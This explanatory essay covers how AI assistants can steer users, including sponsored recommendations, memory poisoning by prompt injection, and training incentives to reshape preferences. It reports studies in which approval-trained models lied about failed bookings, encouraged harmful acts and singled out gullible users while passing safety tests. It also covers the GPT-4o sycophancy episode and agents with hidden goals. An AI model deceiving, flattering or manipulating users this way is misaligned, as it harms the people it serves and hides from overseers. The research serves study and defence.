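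In 143 such comparisons, the sales message led to 11 more acceptances (7.7 percentage points) with one model as the traveller and 5 more (3.5 points) with another. Liu chose cases where the traveller was close to undecided, so the effect across all bookings would probably be smaller. The factual description contained no sales language, so some of the difference may come from enthusiasm, which an assistant might show even without a commission. Because the travellers were simulated, the test doesn't measure how many real people would change their booking.

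An assistant can also steer a user before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that chooses its questions to favour a sponsored product. Suppose hotel B, the sponsored hotel, has a pool, and hotel A is close to Ana's favourite part of town. The assistant asks whether she would like a pool, and she truthfully says yes. It never asks about location, which matters more to her. A separate program that has no information about the sponsorship then matches hotels to her answers and recommends B.

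Checking the final recommendation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it follows correctly from what Ana said. If the assistant saves her answer, the next search will favour hotels with pools too, even if nobody is paying for the promotion by then. The study tests this idea with synthetic shoppers and includes cases where the sponsored product is the best choice. A question about pools can be reasonable, so a single conversation rarely shows why the assistant asked it.

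*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues for separating the two roles. A general assistant should stay neutral between merchants, even if it sells less, and brands that want a salesperson should provide their own agent with a clearly disclosed commercial role. OpenAI is testing something similar with Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, September 2026). Ana would then know whose agent she was talking to. But a sales conversation gives a business far more chances to persuade her than a few lines of text under an answer, and she might confuse the two agents when both appear in the same app.

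### Recommendations planted by outsiders

Businesses without an agreement with the operator can also try to influence an assistant. Assistants read web pages, emails and documents for their users, and any of these can contain text meant for the assistant instead of the user. Getting an assistant to follow such text is called prompt injection. Maier and colleagues note that the security project OWASP lists it among the top ten risks of language models.

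Memory can make the effect last. If a web page gets Ana's assistant to save a note that she trusts a particular booking site, the note can influence every later trip. The note may look just like a preference she stated herself. The assistant would probably retrieve it whenever she asks about hotels, and the language model may follow it because it is presented as a memory.

In this case, the operator may be honest and the assistant may be trying to do what Ana wants. The booking site is trying to influence her, so examining the assistant's goals would reveal nothing wrong. The useful evidence is the note's source. Zep and MemOS are designed to record the source, but a system that stores only the sentence "User trusts this booking site" has no record showing that the statement didn't come from Ana.

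## How training on acceptance can reward changing the user

An assistant can end up steering Ana even if neither its operator nor an outsider wants it to. Suppose the operator trains it to make suggestions that she accepts. The assistant can raise its score by finding trips she likes or by changing what she likes so that she is easier to please, since an acceptance counts the same either way. This is an influence incentive, meaning that the assistant scores higher on its training objective by changing the user. The assistant's profile of Ana can stay accurate as she changes, whereas a self-confirming profile becomes less accurate.

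### From a suggestion to the reward

A diagram helps to find the incentive here, as it did with the hotel commission. It has four boxes in a row, with an arrow from each to the next: the assistant's suggestion, Ana's preferences, her acceptance of later suggestions, and the reward, which is the number that training tries to increase. The first arrow represents the fact that the trips Ana sees can change what she wants. Another arrow runs straight from the suggestion to acceptance, because she is more likely to accept a trip that already suits her.

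*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward. Ana's preferences are on such a path, because a suggestion can change them and they affect what she accepts. The weather in Lisbon also affects what she accepts, but it isn't on such a path because a suggestion can't change it.

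The path shows only that an incentive is possible. To find out whether there is one, we start from the assistant's best possible behaviour and imagine that Ana had the preferences a different suggestion, d, would have given her, with everything else unchanged. The incentive exists if this would change the expected reward:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the reward and X_d stands for her preferences after suggestion d.

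Suppose Ana likes small guesthouses. They vary a lot, so the assistant often guesses wrong and earns 0.6 acceptances a round. Package resorts are much alike. If the assistant suggests only resorts, she accepts 0.4 a round for two rounds, then gets used to them and accepts 0.8 a round from then on. The horizon, H, is the number of rounds over which training adds up the reward. For horizons of at least two rounds, the totals are

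serving her tastes = 0.6H

reshaping them = 2 × 0.4 + 0.8(H − 2) = 0.8H − 0.8

| Horizon | Serving her present tastes | Reshaping them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 rounds | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 rounds | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 rounds | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 rounds | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Reshaping earns more total reward once the horizon exceeds four rounds. A learner that counts only one round of reward never chooses it, because reshaping always lowers the first round's reward by 0.2. Some training methods have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the reward by a factor γ for each round of delay. Reshaping then earns more if γ is above about 0.71 (γ² > 0.5).

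More generally, if changing a user takes k rounds, costs c acceptances in each of them and gains g in every later round, it pays when

H > k(1 + c/g)

Any gain, however small, makes the change worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for a person who can change once and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

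The idea comes from research on recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose choices were easier to predict if they had certain tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly all of them towards one such taste. A recommender that looked only one step ahead had the same effect, but a weaker one. The researchers designed the simulation to reward changing users, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders do so.

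### Training a language model on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when users' approval is its reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Another language model wrote the opening situations, and others played the users and rated the replies.

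The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the kind of feedback chatbot companies get from users for free. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and picked out those with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained the model to give more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.

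| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model sees | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
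| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, also became much more harmful.

The four settings don't all test the same thing. In the therapy and politics settings, the user already wants encouragement or agreement, so the model can win approval without changing the user. In the booking setting, the model gives the user a false belief, and in the advice setting it changes what the user does. The advice setting is the closest to Ana's resorts, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They designed it so that users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

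The conversations were also short, lasting one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can lead a model to find ways of winning approval that harm the user, but it doesn't test whether a model would reshape someone's tastes over many conversations.

### How the model singled out a few users

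In the first version of the therapy setting, every user approved of harmful encouragement. The researchers then made only a minority "gameable", meaning they rewarded it, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without these hints.

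In a hypothetical case, harmful encouragement raises approval from 0.4 to 0.9 among the 2% and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 among everyone else. Average approval is then highest when the assistant gives harmful encouragement only to the 2%.

| Whom the model encourages | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.792 |
| Everybody | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214 |
| Only the gameable users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802 |

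A model that can't tell users apart gets the highest average approval by encouraging none of them. Once it has information about each user, it can raise that average by encouraging a few, even though this harms them. The gain is only 0.01, which an operator would probably take for a slightly better product.

### Why filtering and safety training fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. In the first, they used GPT-4o mini to find conversations with harmful replies and removed them before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one that used the harmful replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather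 in New York. This is harder for a filter to catch, because a good travel agent might say the same thing.

The second method mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful. It scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, though, so the safety training mainly made the problem harder to detect. Those tests were already poor at detecting it. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model, presumably because few test questions came from anyone resembling a gameable user.

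The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it was planning to deceive them. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the model may have produced this justification after the fact. Either way, an operator couldn't rely on the model to report harmful advice.

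### Evidence from real users

Simulated users can show what a model learns if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues answer that a very small minority is enough for a model to learn this behavior. Plausibly, 2% of people would reward flattery, or a lie they can't detect. But real users may be harder to identify than the simulated ones, whose descriptions contained deliberate clues. Companies also usually combine user feedback with other training goals, which may limit how far a model goes to win approval.

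A few months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that pleased users in harmful ways. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened its main reward signal. The incident fits the pattern in the simulations, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

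*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test that Meta ran. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

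| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The growing use of "bye" is a side effect of the Love reward. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye predicted hearts, and the chatbot learned to do it. In some cases, the version with the highest weight on this reward said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the reward. An operator that wanted people to keep chatting would be unlikely to choose this behaviour.

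The experiment shows that training on real users' reactions can make a chatbot less helpful while raising its approval. The chatbot could have earned more hearts by sounding like the messages people already give hearts to, so the experiment doesn't show that it changed anyone's preferences. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where influence could matter a great deal, but the researchers measured users' reactions and not what happened to them.

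In another project, Meta was more cautious about using such feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed to increase engagement. The team found that models trained to predict user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common, and rarely rewarded a useful clarifying question. The team therefore used these predictions only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging.

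The model still overfitted to its reward. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but in the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning sign. This protects Meta from a model that scores well without engaging people, but engagement is still the goal, so it doesn't protect users from a model that engages them by changing what they want.

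### Shorter horizons

In Ana's case, the simplest remedy is to train the assistant to look only one round ahead, since the resort plan is never the better choice over one round. This also rules out any other influence that takes longer to work, but not influence that raises acceptance at once and lowers it later. Suppose the assistant labels an ordinary fare "last chance". Ana accepts with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, but then trusts the assistant less and accepts with probability only 0.4 in each later round. An assistant trained to look one round ahead uses the label because 0.7 is more than 0.6, while one trained to look two rounds ahead doesn't, because the label yields 1.1 expected acceptances over two rounds instead of 1.2.

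In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues illustrate this point with clickbait, noting that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its GPT-4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may well reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but it would also reward the assistant for gradually changing what satisfies them.

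It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Meta trained its characters one reply at a time, which suggests a very short horizon, but it also compared versions and training methods by users' engagement over seven days, and adopted a new method partly because engagement was higher with it. If one version had made people more eager to return by the end of the week, these comparisons could have favoured it despite the single-reply training.

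### Ignoring the path through preferences

Another remedy keeps the long horizon but stops Ana's changed preferences from affecting the reward. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a social media system for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions instead of their real clicks. For Ana, the operator could save a copy of her choice model in January and use it to score every suggestion that year. The resorts would then earn 0.4 in every round, however much she came to like them, so changing her tastes would not increase the assistant's reward.

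This works only if the saved model doesn't already include the effects of influence. If it had learned from people who saw many resort offers in a row, it might predict that acceptance rises over time, and the incentive would return. Carey and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive to control one thing achieves little if something else can stand in for it. An assistant with no incentive to change Ana's tastes might still have one to change her mood or her idea of a normal price, with much the same effect.

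Even a perfect copy would cause problems when Ana changes for her own reasons. If she takes up cycling in June, the assistant will still earn reward for the city breaks she liked in January, and may even try to steer her back to them. The 2024 paper calls this lock-in. Updating the copy every year wouldn't always help, because someone the system has already influenced may sincerely ask for more of the same.

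Scoring by a person's original preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that scores by this ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

### Penalising changes in preference

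An operator could instead allow preferences to change but penalise the assistant for changes it causes. This requires estimating how preferences would have changed without the assistant. The 2022 recommender paper bases its estimate on the tastes users would develop if they saw randomly chosen items, and calls these changes natural preference shifts. The recommender's score has three equally weighted parts: how much users like each item now, how much they would have liked it with their original tastes, and how much they would have liked it after natural shifts. The table shows the totals in the simulation.

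| Recommender | Users' current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system looks best by the only measure most companies record, but users with their original tastes would have got nothing from it. The penalty largely fixes this, but it reduces engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though a company that earns money from engagement is unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

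The researchers also knew the true rules by which tastes changed in their simulation, which no operator knows for real users. When they estimated these rules from past behaviour, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the estimates made the unpenalised one look better than it was. Random recommendations are also a questionable substitute for life without a recommender. The penalty applies even to welcome changes, so a language tutor would lose points if its student came to enjoy Portuguese novels.

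### Asking which changes users endorse

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that neither of these last two remedies can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. To do that, a system has to know the user's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that protected this taste would prevent a change the author would welcome.

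They propose that a system should predict how a recommendation might change someone and ask for consent before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and ask whether they are correct. Ana's assistant might tell her that people who try a few resorts often stop looking at guesthouses, then ask whether she wants to see more resorts. She might decline but accept suggestions that would help her enjoy long train journeys, because she wants to fly less.

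However, the assistant could change Ana's answers too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could shift people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their apparent consent. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable, which would make this harder, but they don't know how much harder. If training rewards the assistant when Ana says yes, the assistant also has an incentive to ask when she is tired, or to describe the change in whatever words are most likely to persuade her.

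### Whose preferences count

All four remedies require choosing which version of Ana should judge the result. Suppose she takes ten trips. At first, a guesthouse trip is worth 8 to her and a resort trip 3. If the assistant books resorts from the start, after two trips she values a resort at 10 and a guesthouse at 4. The table shows the total value of all ten trips under three rules from the 2024 paper.

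| Whose preferences judge the trips | Ten guesthouses | Ten resorts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's at the start | 80 | 30 |
| Ana's at the time of each trip | 80 | 86 |
| Ana's at the end | 80 | 100 |

The first rule favours guesthouses and the other two favour resorts. Recommenders trained on engagement roughly follow the second rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to the third, since people judge a reply after it has affected them. An assistant trained under the third rule has the most to gain from changing Ana, because she judges it only after she has changed.

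The numbers alone don't show whether the original Ana should decide. Suppose the second option is travelling alone, which Ana avoids out of fear and comes to love after two nervous trips. The table would be the same, yet many people would now want the assistant to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a mathematical description of how preferences change may not be enough to determine which preferences should count. Someone has to make a value judgement, as with separating tastes from mistakes.

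They compare eight rules and find that each either allows harmful influence or prevents too much that is useful. The most cautious, which they propose, lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. Under this rule, the assistant could still get Ana a refund for an overpriced fare, because both the Ana who loves guesthouses and the Ana who loves resorts would be glad of the money, but it couldn't move her to resorts if she would otherwise have booked guesthouses. When a person's possible selves disagree strongly enough, the rule allows the assistant only to do nothing, and the researchers suggest that developers should then consider whether to build the system at all.

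## What experiments on people show about personalised influence

Researchers can measure how much a detailed user model helps an assistant influence people only by comparing the same AI with and without information about the user. Many of the best-known results come from other comparisons, such as AI against human persuaders, so they mainly show how persuasive AI is in general.

Knowing the user helps only if different messages work on different people. Let e(m, u) be how far message m moves user u. The gain from choosing the best message for each person, instead of the best single message for everyone, is

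G = meanᵤ [maxₘ e(m, u)] − maxₘ [meanᵤ e(m, u)]

Suppose an advertisement about food moves half of all travellers by 10 points and the other half by 4, and one about museums does the reverse. Shown to everyone, either advertisement moves travellers by 7 points on average. An assistant that always picks the right one for each traveller moves them by 10, so G is 3. If it picks wrongly a quarter of the time, it moves them by 8.5 on average, and if it picks wrongly half the time, it moves them by 7, no more than a single advertisement would. If the same message works best on everybody, G is 0 however much the assistant knows about them.

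### Studies that found an advantage

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 people. In the last one, ChatGPT wrote each of the 297 participants an advertisement for a weekend in Rome to suit their most pronounced trait, such as high extraversion, based on personality scores the researchers already had. People who saw this version first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic version first, though nobody had to pay for anything. The margin of error puts that difference anywhere from a few dollars to about $230. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the two versions, the difference was $58. Advertisements for sneakers showed no clear difference.

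Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 tests found a significant effect. But most of these tests compared advertisements written for different personalities. One, for example, measured whether extraverts preferred the extraverted iPhone advertisement to the introverted one. Such a comparison exaggerates the benefit of knowing the user. In the travel example, the right advertisement beats the wrong one by 6 points but beats a random choice between them by only 3.

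In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had 440 people, and then another 804, rate real political advertisements from Facebook. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it suited their level of openness to experience, a personality trait. However, these ratings don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. In experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave to charity.

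Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, and measured their opinions before and after. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate by 81%. GPT-4 without them raised the odds by 22%, which could be chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without.

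The 81% figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an estimate for the facts alone, an increase of about 49% in the odds. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, so the experiment doesn't establish that the facts helped.

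### Studies that found little

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Some messages used between one and nine correct facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, while others used incorrect facts or, in the generic messages, none. The correctly targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, the wrongly targeted ones by 3.12 and the generic ones by 6.20. The generic messages' lead over the correctly targeted ones could be due to chance, but there was no sign that targeting helped. Messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one.

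On support for NATO, the generic message moved opinion most, by 8.37 points, compared with 5.62 for correct targeting and 0.96 for wrong targeting. Comparing only the two targeted conditions would have made personalisation look very effective.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, moved from single messages to conversations. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

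- They put the person's opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, in the prompt.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations together with the opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts about the people in them.
- They trained a reward model on the same kinds of information to predict which reply would persuade this person most, and sent that reply.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1. The experiment was large enough to measure this benefit precisely. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points, about twenty times as much, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 more.

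*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so personalising from a mistaken user model can work less well than not personalising at all.

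### Why the results differ

For each of the four main studies, the table lists what the AI knew about people, what people did, and what difference that information made compared with the same AI without it.

| Study | What the AI knew | What people did | What the information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | Said what they would pay | $117 for a trip, nothing clear for sneakers |
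| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debated for ten minutes | 49% higher odds of agreement, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Read one message | 1.4 points less, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Talked for about nine minutes | 0.43 points |

The task probably explains part of the difference. People want different things from a weekend in Rome, so the writer has something to tailor. A sneaker offers less to tailor, and a political argument may rest on facts that move most people in the same direction, which would make G small. Matz and colleagues also suggest that tailoring works better for expensive purchases, where people worry more about choosing well. In both respects, Ana's trips are closer to the case where personal information helped.

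The kind of data supplied may matter too. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertising studies, objected that demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) answered that age, race and party strongly shape political views and are the facts campaigns actually have, but agreed that richer data might give a different result. The later experiment with 76,977 people weakens the objection, because its models had people's own reasons for their opinions and still gained less than a point.

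Conversation also narrows the gap between the two versions, because a model that starts with no information about a person can learn a lot from their first few replies. These experiments therefore measure only what a profile adds to what the model learns in conversation. An assistant that sends Ana a single unasked message has only her profile to work from.

None of the four studies gave the AI anything like Ana's booking history. The reward model in the third kind of personalisation comes closest to a choice model, but it learned from other people's conversations and had no record of the participant's own past choices. So we can't judge from the small gains how much an assistant could influence Ana by knowing that she takes the first option late at night.

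### How AI beat debate champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and no individual debater did better than the AI average.

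Personalisation doesn't appear to explain this. The researchers told the models to persuade by giving information and reported no comparison with and without a user profile. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

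The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The researchers suggest that making more claims may raise the chance that one of them suits the listener. If so, an assistant can partly compensate for knowing little about a user by making more claims. An assistant that doesn't know what Ana cares about could list twenty advantages of a hotel and let her find the one that matters to her.

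In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do with real money, although a pound is a small stake. The effects faded over time. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation.

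### Agents with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of advice from an AI working for somebody else, as distinct from open persuasion. The study had 233 participants, about 39 per group. Each person considered three invented situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one with hidden subscription costs.

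Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with one of three agents based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Agent | Purchases | Emotional problems |
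|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, so the hidden goal added about 27 points by the abstract's figures, or about 33 by the others. Either way the effect is large, and the list of tactics did not increase it. An operator could therefore steer its users with just an instruction, without expertise in psychology.

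Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. For purchases, 13.2% of participants who talked to the second agent and 28.9% of those who talked to the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

All three agents, including the helpful one, received the participant's personality scores, so this experiment doesn't measure the value of a user model. The situations were hypothetical and the products had no brands, so people had little reason to hold on to their first choice. Someone spending their own money might resist more.

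Salvi and colleagues' study of sponsored books suggests that steering also works on choices people make for themselves. The share of the 2,012 participants who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%, depending on the form of promotion. Choosing at random would give 20%.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments put people into a conversation about the thing the AI wanted to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked what happens when the AI has to wait for an opening. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them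 into three groups:

- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- For the second, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The third kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, ranging from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

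Lack of opportunity was one reason for the small effect. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home screen. We can estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument by dividing the overall effect by the difference in exposure between the groups, which was 51 percentage points:

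0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of opportunity isn't the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also shorter: sentences mentioning basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing mattered too, since people answered the survey straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert remark. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimate for those who received the argument doubled to 0.14. The researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal, because it depends on what people chose to talk about.

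People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but they were paid to have ten conversations a week.

The result is reassuring about covert political campaigns, at least those run by changing a chatbot's instructions, but less so about shopping and travel. A chatbot has to wait for basic income to come up, but Ana's assistant can naturally mention a hotel almost every time she plans a trip, and it can also raise the subject by messaging her first. It doesn't need to change a lasting opinion, because the operator earns its commission even if she prefers hotel B only for the two minutes it takes to book.

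Every participant had a chatbot that could use the preferences they brought to the experiment, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a user model either. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Suggestions that arrive while people write

An assistant can also influence people without arguing, by finishing their sentences. In the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), those whose writing assistant favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side than people who wrote without suggestions. Their own views shifted as well. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary and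 no greater than advertising causes, but they later sent participants a debrief explaining the experiment, which 1,469 people completed.

Like Ana's cheap flight, these suggestions are unasked. The writer asked at most for help with writing, not for an opinion. One explanation of how the suggestions work, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write alone search their memory for ideas, while people with an opinionated assistant spend more of their effort judging and developing the ideas on the screen. A writer can reject any single suggestion and still end up writing about the topics the assistant chose.

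People may not notice that a system's suggestions are slanted, especially when they agree with the slant. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a system that favoured either praise or criticism. Writers whose opinion closely matched the system's slant did not notice it. One participant saw that the suggestions were mostly negative but assumed the system knew the film was bad. Another said that constant negative suggestions had convinced them, and that they would otherwise have written a more positive review. These findings come from interviews with a few people, so they illustrate how the influence can work but don't show how common it is.

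*When Stereotypes GTG* cites research in which suggestions of a whole paragraph influenced opinions more than shorter ones did. This suggests that an assistant that drafts entire emails would influence its users more than one that completes phrases.

An accepted suggestion could also distort the user model, as Ana's answer to the question about hotel pools could. If she presses Tab to accept a phrase, the assistant may save it as a preference she stated in her own words. The writing experiments didn't test this. They gave everyone in a group the same slant, and they measured opinions about public questions, not purchases.

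Warning people may not be enough to protect them. Matz and colleagues divided 471 people into three groups. They told one group that AI had written the advertisements, told another that AI had also tailored them to different personalities, and gave the third no notice. The notices did not detectably change how much people preferred advertisements that suited their personalities. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

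Other kinds of warning look more promising. Velez and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which people who saw a language model as politically biased were harder to persuade, and another in which a short lesson about AI gave some protection. Perhaps a warning works better when it gives people a reason to distrust the advice than when it only names the author. Both studies concern political persuasion, where people expect someone to have an agenda, and people may be less wary of a suggested phrase in an email.

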